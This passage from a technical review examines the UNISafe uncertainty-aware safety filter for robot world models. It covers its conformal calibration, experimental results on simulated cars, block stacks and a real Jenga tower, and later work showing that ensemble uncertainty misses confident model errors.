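| Block plucking (simulated) | 100 | 0.05 | 96th smallest | Beta(96, 5) | 0.021 | 2.4% |
| Jenga | 30 | 0.10 | 28th smallest | Beta(28, 3) | 0.052 | 15% |

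The calibration is therefore weakest on Jenga, the one task with real hardware. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee fixes only the mean coverage across calibration sets, while the lower tail of the distribution gives the risk of an unlucky set. The spread of coverage shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration points (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). At that rate, halving it for Jenga would take about 120 recordings. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 points for most purposes, which at a tolerance of 0.10 typically gives coverage between 0.88 and 0.92.

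Thirty recordings also limit how small the tolerance can be. At α_cal = 0.05 the procedure would pick the largest of the 30 values, so a single odd recording would determine ε. At 0.03 it would need the 31st smallest value, which doesn't exist.

With so few recordings, the mix of outcomes also matters. Seo and colleagues do not report how many of the 30 ended in a collapse. If the mix matched the training data, there were about 20 successes, six random movements and four collapses. If the ensemble also disagrees most while a tower is falling, the four collapses would have the four highest values of Q. The 28th smallest value, which sets ε, would then be the second-lowest of those four, so ε would reflect how uncertain the model is about a falling tower. Any step less uncertain than that would pass the uncertainty check. Calibrating on successes alone would avoid this, but the guarantee would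 then cover only successes.

### What a flag means, and what a pass means

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only familiar data and that a familiar step can still be mispredicted. They do not make the arguments below about base rates, single flagged steps, selection and the filter's own interventions. Those arguments follow from considering the calibration and the safety equation together, with some support from papers on related methods.

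They write that the filter can reliably classify a step above ε as out-of-distribution, because such scores are rare among familiar steps. This inference also depends on how common unfamiliar steps are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 steps are unfamiliar and the filter flags all of them, along with 10% of the 990 familiar ones. Only 10 of the 109 flagged steps are then unfamiliar. For a safety filter, the main consequence is needless interventions, but a flag alone is also weak evidence that a step is unfamiliar.

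The calibration procedure doesn't limit the share of unfamiliar steps that pass. If we replaced the ensemble's score with a random number, the guarantee on the false-alarm rate would still hold, because the random numbers for new familiar trajectories would have the same distribution as those for the old ones. But the filter would flag unfamiliar steps no more often than familiar ones. How well it detects unfamiliar steps therefore depends on the quality of the score.

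In the corridor test, all the scores were calibrated on the same data, yet the filters classified anywhere from 2.4% to 43.8% of unsafe states as safe. Evidence that the filter detects unfamiliar steps has to come from tests like this one.

Calibration never compares a prediction with the next camera image, so the score still does not measure the world model's error. *When World Models Lie*, whose filter adapts while the robot runs, applies the same two-level procedure to the distance between predicted and observed latent states. This bounds the prediction error on most steps of most familiar trajectories, which is closer to what is needed for a safety argument.

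### One flagged step is enough

The guarantee allows a familiar trajectory to contain some flagged steps. For example, a recorded Jenga pull of 300 steps can have 30 steps above ε and still count as covered. The safety equation takes a minimum, so a single flagged step makes the whole trajectory count as a failure.

The guarantee also allows the flagged steps to fall in the same place every time. Suppose the ensemble disagrees most in the two seconds when the block breaks free, because friction makes that moment hard to predict. Those 30 steps may exceed ε in every recording. The guarantee still holds, because 90% of each trajectory's steps are below ε, but the filter stops every attempt to pull out a block.

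Errors also concentrated in this way in the maze experiment, though there the errors were missed hazards. One of the three filters accepted 1.8% of all hazards, as calibrated, but 15.3% of block hazards. Its encoder had not kept the block's position, and the calibration averaged over wall and block hazards.

Angelopoulos and Bates address this for known groups by calibrating each one separately. A Jenga filter could have one threshold for approaching the tower, another for pulling and another for placing. This needs a reliable way to tell the phases apart, and 30 recordings would still give only 30 values of Q per phase. Separate thresholds would also raise ε for the pull, the phase in which an unfamiliar step is most likely to bring the tower down.

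The per-trajectory maximum would match the safety equation, since both reject a run based on its single worst step. Seo and colleagues instead use the quantile, which doesn't match the equation but gives a threshold low enough to flag some states. The mismatch does less harm for an arm that can stop in a familiar pose, because the arm may lose the ability to pull but keep most of its other safe states.

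### The search looks for the score's mistakes

Calibration covers only recorded steps, but the maximum over actions in the safety equation can select exactly the unrecorded steps where the score is wrong.

Decision theorists call a related effect the optimizer's curse. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value is overestimated. In UNISafe, the options with overestimated values include steps whose uncertainty the ensemble underestimates.

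If the score wrongly passes each unfamiliar action with 5% probability, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three unfamiliar steering commands passes is 14%. For twenty unfamiliar directions for a robot arm, it is 64%. Real scores are similar for similar actions, so there are effectively fewer independent tries than actions. Even so, a bound on the average share of unfamiliar steps that pass would not bound that share among the steps the fallback policy chooses.

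Seo and colleagues calibrate the threshold on recorded trajectories but apply it in training to the imagined runs from which the value function learns. These runs follow the learner's own actions, so each optimisation step can take them further from the recordings. *Conformal Policy Control* describes a similar feedback loop, in which aggressive optimisation moves the data towards regions where the estimates are poor, giving the optimiser more errors to exploit.

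When the true outcome is available, one can test whether low uncertainty scores go with large prediction errors. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) checked how closely ensemble-based uncertainty penalties track a model's actual prediction error, first on data that other policies had collected and then, in a separate test, on the data that arise when a policy exploits the model. A comparable check for a safety filter would score the steps that the trained fallback policy takes, execute those steps in a simulator, and count how many have low scores but large errors.

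### The filter changes what happens next

The guarantee assumes that a new trajectory comes from the same source as the calibration recordings, which is no longer quite true once the filter intervenes. When an operator yanks a block and the fallback policy eases it back in, the trajectory becomes a series of half-finished pulls and corrections, and the recordings may contain nothing similar. The guarantee is therefore least reliable for runs in which the filter intervenes.

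Setting the threshold ε is also circular, because ε shapes the filter, the filter shapes the trajectories, and the trajectories determine which ε would be right. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the equivalent in planning around people a chicken-and-egg problem. A car plans around a margin that represents the uncertainty about a pedestrian's path, but the pedestrian reacts to the car, so the plan changes that uncertainty.

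Tabbara and colleagues' filter switches to a fallback policy when a calibrated lower bound on the safety value reaches zero. They collect the calibration data with an uncalibrated version of the filter, and acknowledge that the calibrated version may switch at different moments and visit different states. They address this with a second calibration, in which they run the finished filter from fresh starting states, record the lowest true safety margin of each run, and calibrate on those margins. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* faces the same problem because it calibrates on random pushes, and it leaves the extension to a planner's own actions to future work.

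The same second stage would suit UNISafe because it would test the whole system, not only the detection of unfamiliar steps. Suppose the arm plays 30 rounds of Jenga with the filter running, and the tower stands every time. If a further round is exchangeable with those 30, the chance that it has a lower margin than all of them is at most 1 in 31. The test would require 30 real rounds with a filter that nobody has yet certified. The result would hold only for the task policy or operator in those rounds, so a new operator would need a new set.

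## Does the augmented filter prevent failures, and what does it cost?

The calibration limits only how often the filter flags familiar steps, so the evidence that UNISafe prevents failures must come from experiments. In the corridor test, where the recordings contained no failures, uncertainty alone identified most of the unsafe states. Seo and colleagues also tested the filter on a simulated car, a simulated stack of blocks and a real Jenga tower. In these experiments they gave it labelled failures as well, and compared it with LatentSafe, which uses only the labelled failures.

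### A car with few recorded crashes

The car, which moves like the one in the corridor test, has to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres in the middle of a square frame 2 metres wide. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 1,000 expert trajectories and 50 random ones. The expert steered at random while the car was clear of danger, and used the exact safety value function to choose only safe commands at the boundary of the unsafe set. The expert trajectories therefore contain no crashes and no states from which a crash was inevitable. With the random trajectories included, about 1.1% of the recorded states are failures.

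Trained on these data, LatentSafe classified 30% of the truly unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. Balanced accuracy was 0.84 for LatentSafe and 0.94 for UNISafe. These figures imply that LatentSafe rejected about 2% of the truly safe states and UNISafe about 7%.

Seo and colleagues then let the learned fallback policies drive the car from about 10,000 starting states in which the exact solution can avoid the obstacle. In 181 hard cases, the car starts out pointing towards the obstacle. UNISafe kept the car safe in 82% of these and LatentSafe in 63%, which is about 33 crashes for UNISafe and 67 for LatentSafe. Over all starting states, the rates were 97% and 98% respectively.

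Judging by the overall figures, UNISafe did worse on the easier starts. LatentSafe crashed about 200 times in total and UNISafe about 300, so outside the hard cases UNISafe crashed roughly twice as often, though still in under 3% of runs. Seo and colleagues do not comment on this difference, and it may be due to chance because they report no repeated training runs for the car.

They also varied the number of random trajectories while keeping the 1,000 expert ones:

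| Random trajectories | Recorded states that are failures | Accuracy of the failure classifier | Balanced accuracy, LatentSafe | Balanced accuracy, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 6.7% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With no random trajectories, LatentSafe scores 0.50, the same as a filter that calls every state safe. The classifier's accuracy in that row is 0.82, but labeling every state safe would give about the same accuracy because the obstacle covers only about a fifth of the frame. UNISafe reaches 0.84 on the same data. The gap closes between 100 and 500 random trajectories, and beyond that the OOD failure set neither helps nor hurts.

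LatentSafe's score fell from 0.84 to 0.75 when the data grew from 50 to 100 random trajectories, which suggests that chance in training can shift a score by nearly 0.1. This makes the size of the gaps in the middle rows uncertain, but UNISafe is ahead in every row up to 100 trajectories.

The OOD failure set thus matters most when the data barely cover the dangerous states. For a car with three state variables, a few hundred random drives cover them well enough. Data for a Jenga arm will probably never cover them well, because a tower can fall in too many ways.

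### The exemption outside the frame

All these car results depend on the exemption mentioned earlier, which uses the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the frame.

This exemption matters because the car cannot stop and its tightest turning circle is 1.6 metres across. To stay inside a 2-metre frame forever, it would have to keep circling the obstacle. With the penalty on everywhere, the safe set would shrink to the states from which the car can enter that loop. A car near the right-hand edge and heading right, away from the obstacle, would count as unsafe.

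The 7% of safe states that UNISafe rejected therefore leaves out the rule's largest potential drawback in this task. An engineer building a camera-based filter would instead have to record drives outside the frame, or rely on a separately trained detector for when the car has left the scene. Seo and colleagues describe no such exemption for the manipulation tasks, so those results can reflect this drawback.

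### Pulling a block out of a stack

In the simulated task, a Franka arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block lands on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained a task policy by reinforcement learning, with rewards for progress and a penalty of 10 for dropping a block. It still failed in 41% of runs. They used 3,000 of its trajectories, good and bad, to train the world model, and then tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions. A run counts as unfinished if time runs out without success or failure. Besides the standard filter, they built versions of UNISafe with other uncertainty scores:

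| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7.2% |
| UNISafe (Jensen–Rényi divergence) | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 37.7% |
| UNISafe with the variance of the ensemble's means | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 50.9% |
| UNISafe with the largest predicted noise level | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 38.7% |
| UNISafe with a density estimate | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 27.9% |

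With 1,000 runs, the sampling error on each rate is about one and a half percentage points. The ten-point gap in failures between LatentSafe and UNISafe is far too large to come from the choice of starting positions, but retraining both filters could change it.

Per 100 runs, LatentSafe had 11 fewer failures and ten more successes than running with no filter. UNISafe, which adds the OOD failure set, prevented another ten failures, but only about four of those runs became successes and the rest ended unfinished. UNISafe also overrode five times as many steps as LatentSafe, and the average run grew from 70 steps to 96.

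Seo and colleagues credit UNISafe with the lowest failure rate, but the version that uses the ensemble's variance had a slightly lower one, 0.18 against 0.20. The difference is within sampling error, and the variance version left 28% of runs unfinished and succeeded less often than the unfiltered policy, presumably because the variance flags ordinary, noisy contact between blocks. Using the Jensen–Rényi divergence instead raised the success rate by 18 percentage points, an advantage that the nearly noise-free corridor could hardly show.

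Which steps the filter overrides matters more than how many. The version that uses the largest predicted noise level overrode about as many steps as the standard one but failed in 25% of runs, compared with 20% for the standard version.

### Harder blocks and a different task policy

Seo and colleagues repeated the test in a harder setting, with varied block sizes, weights and friction. They also added a second task policy, a diffusion policy trained by imitation on 200 safe trajectories.

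| Setting and task policy | Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, diffusion policy | None | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| | LatentSafe | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| | UNISafe | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Hard, reinforcement learning | None | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| | LatentSafe | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| | UNISafe | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Hard, diffusion policy | None | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
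| | LatentSafe | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| | UNISafe | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

In both settings, the diffusion policy failed more often with LatentSafe than with no filter. This is likely because a fallback policy that steers toward imagined jumps can choose a worse action than the one it replaces. Seo and colleagues report that in the hard setting, LatentSafe detects the danger too late and then proposes abrupt actions that cause the fall.

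UNISafe reduced failures and raised the success rate in every row, but many runs timed out. With the diffusion policy, about 30% timed out in each setting. In the hard setting, a quarter of runs already timed out without the filter, but in the normal setting the filter raised the share from 4% to 28%.

The fallback policy probably leaves the arm in poses that were not in the imitation policy's 200 demonstrations. *When World Models Lie* similarly attributes the unfinished runs under its own filter to a task policy that was not trained to resume after an intervention. The abrupt switch between policies may add to the problem. In hardware tests for their paper on latent control barrier functions, Nakamura and colleagues found that a switching filter and their smoother filter both reduced failures, but the switching filter made the robot stall more often, while the smoother one improved task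 success.

### Why a failure set and not a softer penalty?

Offline reinforcement learning has gentler ways to discourage unfamiliar actions, and Seo and colleagues tested three of them on the block task.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the critic's training loss that pushes down the values of all actions and pushes up the values of the recorded ones:

α · ( log ∑ₐ exp Q(z, a) − average of Q(z, a) over the recorded actions )

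A small calculation, which is not in their paper, shows what this does to a safety value. Suppose the rest of the loss is half the squared error between Q and its target y on the recorded actions, and the critic can set each value separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(z, a) = y(z, a) − α ( p(a)/β(a) − 1 )

where β(a) is the share of action a among the recorded actions in state z, and p(a) is its share under a softmax of the Q-values, exp Q(z, a) / ∑ exp Q. The shift depends on how common the action was, whether or not it is dangerous.

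Suppose α = 0.2 and, in some Jenga state, 95% of the recorded actions pull the block and 5% ease it back. Pulling now leads to a collapse and has a true value of −0.03, while easing back is safe and has a true value of 0.18. Solving the equation gives about 0.02 for pulling and −0.82 for easing back. Both signs are wrong, so the filter would allow the pull and count the only safe action as a failure.

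In ordinary reinforcement learning, a bias towards recorded actions is often acceptable because the policy only needs to rank actions well. A safety filter also needs a value of zero to mark the boundary between states that can still escape failure and states that cannot. Seo and colleagues tried to correct this boundary by choosing the δ that best separated safe from unsafe states in calibration data. A single δ can correct a uniform shift in the values, but the shift caused by this bias varies with the state and the action.

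UNISafe avoids this problem because its uncertainty term never makes the margin of a confident step negative, so a negative value still has a definite meaning.

CQL learned only from recorded transitions. Its filter overrode 2.3% of steps and failed in 33% of runs, slightly worse than LatentSafe. COMBO applies the same loss to transitions from the world model. Its filter overrode 54.8% of steps and failed in 41% of runs, the same rate as with no filter, while the success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.47. Seo and colleagues conclude that conservative losses make filtering overly conservative, which fits COMBO but not CQL, whose filter rarely intervened. A better summary is that neither method placed the boundary correctly.

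The third approach penalizes uncertainty when training the task policy instead of using a filter. LOMPO, an offline method for camera-based control, subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward. Seo and colleagues used their own uncertainty score, multiplied by 0.5. The resulting policy failed in 63% of runs in the normal setting and 95% in the hard one. Adding UNISafe to this policy reduced the failure rates to 26% and 36%.

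In the normal setting, most of the prevented failures became unfinished runs, whose share rose from 0.01 to 0.33, while success rose only from 0.36 to 0.41. In the hard setting, success rose from 0.05 to 0.41. The comparison shows that the penalty did not make the policy safe at the weight tested, but it doesn't rule out that another weight would. Seo and colleagues add that without any penalty the policy learned nothing useful.

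Seo and colleagues also trained the world model and the filter without labelled failures, on 1,500 successful trajectories, so the filter could recognise a failure only as something unfamiliar. This filter failed in 28% of runs and overrode 13.5% of steps. They call its effectiveness limited, which is fair compared with UNISafe's 20% failure rate. However, it had half as many trajectories to learn from, and it failed less often than LatentSafe in all four combinations of setting and task policy, including 38% against 51% for the diffusion policy in the normal setting. On this task, using only uncertainty was at least as useful as using only failure labels, and UNISafe, which uses both, did better than either.

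### Fifty replayed collapses

Seo and colleagues first let a human operator play with a real Jenga tower while UNISafe was running. They report that the operator could tilt and ease out the block freely and that the filter stepped in when the operator moved erratically, but they give no numbers for this part.

In the measured test, each filter was given the commands from 50 recorded runs that had ended in a collapse. The tower fell in 4 of the 50 replays with UNISafe (8%) and in 41 with LatentSafe (82%). UNISafe overrode about 19% of the steps and LatentSafe about 8%. With 50 runs, the 95% interval for UNISafe's failure rate is about 3% to 19%, but UNISafe clearly did better than LatentSafe in this test.

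Every replayed run had originally failed, so the test cannot measure how often the filter disrupts runs that would have succeeded. A filter that never let the arm move would have had zero failures. Replaying successful pulls would show how many UNISafe causes to fail.

Replaying commands could also make either filter look safer than it would be with a live operator. Each command changes the gripper's pose relative to its current one, so if the fallback policy has moved the arm two centimetres back, every later command starts two centimetres from where the operator gave it. A pull that once brought the tower down may then miss the block. A live operator would see the correction and try again, possibly in a less safe way.

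Seo and colleagues do not say whether the 50 runs came from the 90 collapses in the training data. If they came from those collapses, the test measures how well a filter prevents failures much like those it trained on, and LatentSafe's poor result would be more striking because its classifier had learned from them.

The tower's block configuration also varied only slightly. Seo and colleagues write that the model cannot reliably filter towers with an entirely different arrangement, though it can detect that they are unfamiliar.

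LatentSafe's higher run-time margin (δ = 0.2 against 0.05) probably helped it, but we can learn little from one value per filter about the trade-off between preventing collapses and intervening less often. Running both filters over a range of δ would show how many collapses each prevents at the same rate of intervention.

### What the interventions cost

In the block experiments, UNISafe took more time and left more runs unfinished, but the results don't show how much of this was necessary. UNISafe overrode 37.7% of steps, some of which would have toppled the stack, while others were merely unfamiliar. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* separates such cases by following each proposed action with a backup policy and checking whether the system recovers. Running the same check on the overridden steps in the block simulator would show how many interventions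 were needless, and would take little extra work because the simulator already exists.

The same researchers also measure how much of a filter's caution comes from the encoder. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and compute the overlap, which is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse at least that share to stop every recorded hazard. If the overlap for the block task were large, raising the uncertainty threshold would recover few of the lost runs, and the encoder would need to be improved instead.

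The task policies in these tests also make the filter's drawbacks look small, because even the best policy failed in 41% of unfiltered runs. That left many failures to turn into successes, and UNISafe raised the success rate in every setting. If a policy failed in only 2% of runs, the filter could prevent very few failures and could interrupt many runs that would have succeeded. Seo and colleagues report no figures for such a policy.

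### What other groups have checked

Two Stanford researchers built their own versions of both filters for *When World Models Lie* and tested them on new tasks. In their simulated arm task, UNISafe had the fewest failures when conditions differed from training, but it often left the task unfinished. Both results match the block results. Seo and Bajcsy kept the uncertainty term in their later filter, but this isn't independent support because they are two of UNISafe's three authors.

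No other group seems to have published a replication of the original experiments, including the data sweep for the car, the comparison with CQL, COMBO and LOMPO, and the 50 Jenga replays.

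## What happens when the model is wrong but not uncertain?

UNISafe counts a step as an OOD failure only when the predictors in its ensemble disagree about where the step leads. If they agree on a wrong prediction, UNISafe does not flag the step as OOD and protects against that error no better than LatentSafe does. Seo and colleagues acknowledged that the world model can be wrong on familiar data, and later work shows several ways this happens.

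### A car that drives faster than the model predicts

In *When World Models Lie*, John Cao and Somil Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated Dubins car among obstacles. They then added a slippery zone, absent from the training data, in which the car drives 1.5 times as fast.

In the run Cao and Bansal show, the car enters the zone at step 10. UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changes and stays below its calibrated threshold until the car hits an obstacle. Cao and Bansal also mapped the score over positions and headings, and found no noticeable difference between inside and outside the zone.

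The score D(z, a) depends on the latent state and the action, and neither is unusual here. The training cars presumably drove through the same places with the same steering commands, only more slowly. Every predictor learned how far a car moves at normal speed, so they agree, and more recordings of normal driving would make them agree more closely. Ensemble disagreement is a sign of missing data, not of changes in the world since the data was collected.

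The error matters because a faster car needs more room to turn. If the steering rate stays the same, the turning circle also becomes 1.5 times as wide, but the value function is still based on the old circle. The test is an illustration, though, because Cao and Bansal show individual runs and give no collision rates.

### Measuring the error directly

The next camera image reveals the error that the ensemble misses. At each step the world model has already predicted a latent state ẑₜ, and the encoder then computes zₜ with the help of the new image. Cao and Bansal's filter measures the distance between the two:

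eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖

This distance rises sharply when the car enters the slippery zone, because the car is further along than predicted. The filter stores the errors of the run so far, derives a radius q from them, and judges the proposed action by the lowest safety value within that radius of the next prediction:

V̄(ẑₜ₊₁) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑₜ₊₁‖ ≤ min(qₜ₊₁, q_max)

The filter allows the task action only if V̄ exceeds δ. While the model predicts well, the radius is small, V̄ is close to V, and the filter rarely interferes. In the slippery zone, the radius grew, V̄ fell, and the fallback policy steered the car away in time. The filter computes V̄ by gradient descent, which can stop at a local minimum, so the V̄ it uses may be higher than the true one.

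The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. Ordinary conformal calibration fixes a threshold in advance and relies on new data resembling the old. The adaptive version corrects the threshold as it goes. Its radius is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of the past errors, and after each step it updates αₜ:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which tends to widen the radius, and each hit raises it by 0.01. One miss cancels four hits, so αₜ stays near a fixed level only if about one step in five is a miss.

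Suppose αₜ is 0.2 after ten steps. The radius is then the ninth smallest of the ten errors. If the eleventh error exceeds this radius, αₜ drops to 0.16, and the next radius is the largest of all eleven errors.

This gives a bound on the share of misses that needs no assumption about the data. If αₜ falls to zero or below, the radius becomes infinite, no error can exceed it, and αₜ has to rise again. If αₜ reaches 1, every step counts as a miss and αₜ has to fall. It therefore stays between −λ and 1 + λ. Over T steps, αₜ changes by λ times the difference between αT and the number of misses, so that difference cannot grow without limit:

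| share of misses − α | ≤ r_T, with r_T = (max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (Tλ)

### A weak theorem

An infinite radius would be useless because the search would reach latent states that correspond to nothing physical, so Cao and Bansal cap the radius at q_max. They set q_max from held-out recordings by the two-level procedure that Seo and colleagues use for ε, here with tolerances α_traj for steps and α_cal for trajectories.

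The cap can turn a hit into a miss, so their coverage theorem has to account for both limits. An error larger than min(qₜ, q_max) exceeds at least one of the two. Errors exceed qₜ in at most a share α + r_T of the steps. In a new trajectory of the calibrated kind, they exceed q_max in at most a share α_traj, with probability at least 1 − α_cal. Adding the shares gives the theorem:

P( share of steps with an error beyond the radius ≤ α + α_traj + r_T ) ≥ 1 − α_cal

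The hardware experiments use α = 0.2 and set both tolerances to 0.25. For a run of 300 steps, r_T is about 0.057. The theorem then guarantees, with probability at least 75%, that the error exceeds the radius in at most 51% of the steps. Even in an infinitely long run, the bound would be 45%. That is very little assurance, so any evidence that the filter works has to come from the experiments.

The calibrated part of the theorem also requires the new trajectory to resemble the calibration trajectories. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that this can fail once the fallback policy makes recovery movements missing from the calibration set. It can also fail in the slippery zone, where the error may stay above q_max and the radius cannot grow to cover it.

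The action can be unsafe even if the radius covers the true latent state, because V is still a value function for the slower car. Cao and Bansal call their method reactive and claim no formal safety guarantee.

### Adapting to the critic's own surprises

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, had applied the same adaptive method to a different error. They object that UNISafe can be overly conservative because it keeps the robot out of unseen regions even when they are harmless. Their filter, ACoFi, uses a critic trained without an uncertainty term and corrects it while the robot runs.

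The critic's value Q(zₜ, aₜ) is a forecast of the training target

Rₜ = (1 − γ) ℓ(zₜ) + γ min{ ℓ(zₜ), V(zₜ₊₁) }

The filter can compute this target one step later, after the encoder has processed the next image. Its score is max{Q(zₜ, aₜ) − Rₜ, 0}, so only disappointments count. A forecast of 0.5 followed by a target of 0.3 scores 0.2, and one followed by a target of 0.6 scores zero. With q as the adaptive quantile of past scores, the task action goes ahead only if

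Q(z, a_task) > q + γδ + (1 − γ) ℓ(z)

For γ close to 1, this amounts to raising the run-time margin from δ to about δ + q. Huriot and colleagues prove that, in the long run, task actions lead to a state with V below δ in at most about a fraction α of steps. They call this a soft guarantee. In a simulated car task and a Safety Gymnasium driving task, ACoFi had fewer safety violations than a filter with a fixed threshold, especially when conditions differed from training.

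The guarantee applies to the learned value function V. To connect it to actual safety, Huriot and colleagues assume that errors in the learned value accompany changes in actual safety. Cao and Bansal dispute this assumption. In their slippery-car run, ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, the threshold did not adapt, and the car crashed.

This can happen because V is the lowest margin still to come, not the current distance from the obstacle. If a fast car is further along than expected, V stays the same as long as a slow car in its place could still turn away. Q and R then match, though both are wrong. By the time V drops, it may be too late for the fast car to turn away. ACoFi's score measures whether the critic is consistent with itself, and a critic trained on the wrong dynamics can be perfectly consistent.

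The latent error eₜ, by contrast, rises with any surprise, whether or not it affects safety. In one of Cao and Bansal's hardware runs, it spiked when a tomato bounced around in a dustpan. Such a spike can make the filter more cautious than it needs to be. ACoFi's score would not be affected by a surprise that left V unchanged.

### A globe, a vase and a tomato

Cao and Bansal compared their filter with LatentSafe, UNISafe and ACoFi in a simulated task where a Franka arm puts a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. They trained the world model on 3,000 scripted trajectories, 1,286 of which ended in failure, and used a diffusion policy as the task policy. In ordinary conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others.

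They then changed the conditions at deployment. In one variant, each step of the world model covered 0.2 or 0.05 seconds instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training. In another, the model received images up to four steps old. Their filter had the highest success rate under these shifts and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi.

UNISafe had the fewest failures, but its score repeatedly crossed the threshold and the arm often stalled. Cao and Bansal suspect that the ensemble disagrees more about an arm handling objects than about a toy car. The low failure rate isn't good evidence that the score detected the mismatch, because an arm that keeps stopping rarely knocks over a vase, whatever the reason it stops.

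Cao and Bansal tested the four filters on a real robot arm tipping a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded commands in three conditions, with 20 successful and 20 failed recordings for each. They ran each recording under every filter, for 480 runs in total.

In familiar conditions, all four filters prevented many failures. When the commands jerked the tomato out of the pan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter still prevented many. UNISafe did well because it detected the violent throw as an unfamiliar action.

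In the third condition, the world model received images that were ten steps old, about two thirds of a second at 15 steps a second. UNISafe's score stayed low in the run Cao and Bansal analyse. They hypothesise that an old image is still an ordinary image, so the predictions stay within what the model learned, though they are wrong for the present moment. Their filter rescued twice as many runs as the best of the three others.

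With 20 failed recordings per condition, that gap is at most ten runs. Cao and Bansal also built the competing filters themselves and gave all of them the same δ, although Seo and colleagues had found that LatentSafe needs a higher δ than UNISafe. The replays favour UNISafe in one respect, because the recorded commands continue regardless and the arm cannot stall as it did in simulation. The ranking under delayed images is plausible, but it comes from one task and one group's implementations.

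### Long imagined runs drift towards the familiar

The model went wrong in the slippery zone because the world had changed, but it can also go wrong in an unchanged world, during the long imagined runs used to train the safety value. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent type of world model that UNISafe uses on four simulated control tasks (a cart-pole, a running cheetah, a hopper and a walker). They trained five models per task and added an ensemble of five small predictors, much as Seo and colleagues do, but measured disagreement with a different but related divergence.

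For each model, they picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, and imagined ten 50-step runs from each. They then executed the imagined actions in the simulator and compared the real body positions with the predicted ones, using a decoder they had trained to read the body's position from the latent state.

In the imagined runs, the position error grew steadily from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low throughout the runs from familiar starts, while in those from unfamiliar starts it began high and quickly fell to the same level. When the model received a real observation before each prediction, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar starts as observations came in.

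Berger and colleagues attribute these confident errors to an attractor effect, in which the latent dynamics pull imagined runs towards regions well supported by the training data. The predictors agree there because they were trained on many similar transitions. But a low uncertainty score means only that the next step is right for the imagined state, not that the real robot would be in that state. In their comparison, when an ensemble trained directly on body positions started from unfamiliar states, its runs became unstable and its uncertainty grew with the error.

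Disagreement may have fallen partly because the starting states were chosen for their high scores, and such states tend to be followed by lower-scoring ones. This selection effect cannot explain why the error grew from familiar starts while the score stayed flat. The existence of the attractor is less certain, since Berger and colleagues infer it from two-dimensional plots of the latent space and describe these findings as observations, not as definitive.

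They did not train a safety filter, but the consequences for one follow from the safety equation. The minimum over time gives some protection, since a single step with uncertainty above ε makes the whole route count as a failure, even if the later steps look familiar. The filter would therefore catch a sudden jump out of danger if the jump's uncertainty is above ε, but a slow drift may never produce such a step.

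In a hypothetical example, a Jenga tower leans by 4 degrees and is about to fall. Most recordings show upright towers, so all the predictors reduce the lean by the same 0.2 degrees at every step. After 20 steps, the imagined tower stands straight. The uncertainty never exceeded ε and the classifier found no failure, so the critic learns values for leaning towers as if they straightened on their own.

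The drift would tend to raise safety values wherever the best-supported states are safe. In the Jenga data, 630 of 720 recordings contain no collapse. Berger and colleagues found a similar bias in rewards. Over 5,000 imagined runs per type of model, the predicted rewards were systematically higher than those the same actions earned in the simulator.

UNISafe limits its imagined runs to 30 steps and starts each from a recorded observation, so they have less time to drift. The critic still passes values from one state to the next, so errors can build up beyond a single run. The run-time uncertainty check is less exposed to drift because it looks only one step ahead from a state that the encoder has just updated. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty scores alone cannot remove the effect and that the latent dynamics may have to change.

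### Facts that the latent state leaves out

An accurate model with a perfect uncertainty score can still fail if the latent state omits the fact that determines whether an action is safe. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* tests this on two kitchen-like tasks with a real robot arm. In the first, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift it before the wax exceeds 72°C. An ordinary camera shows only indirect signs of the temperature.

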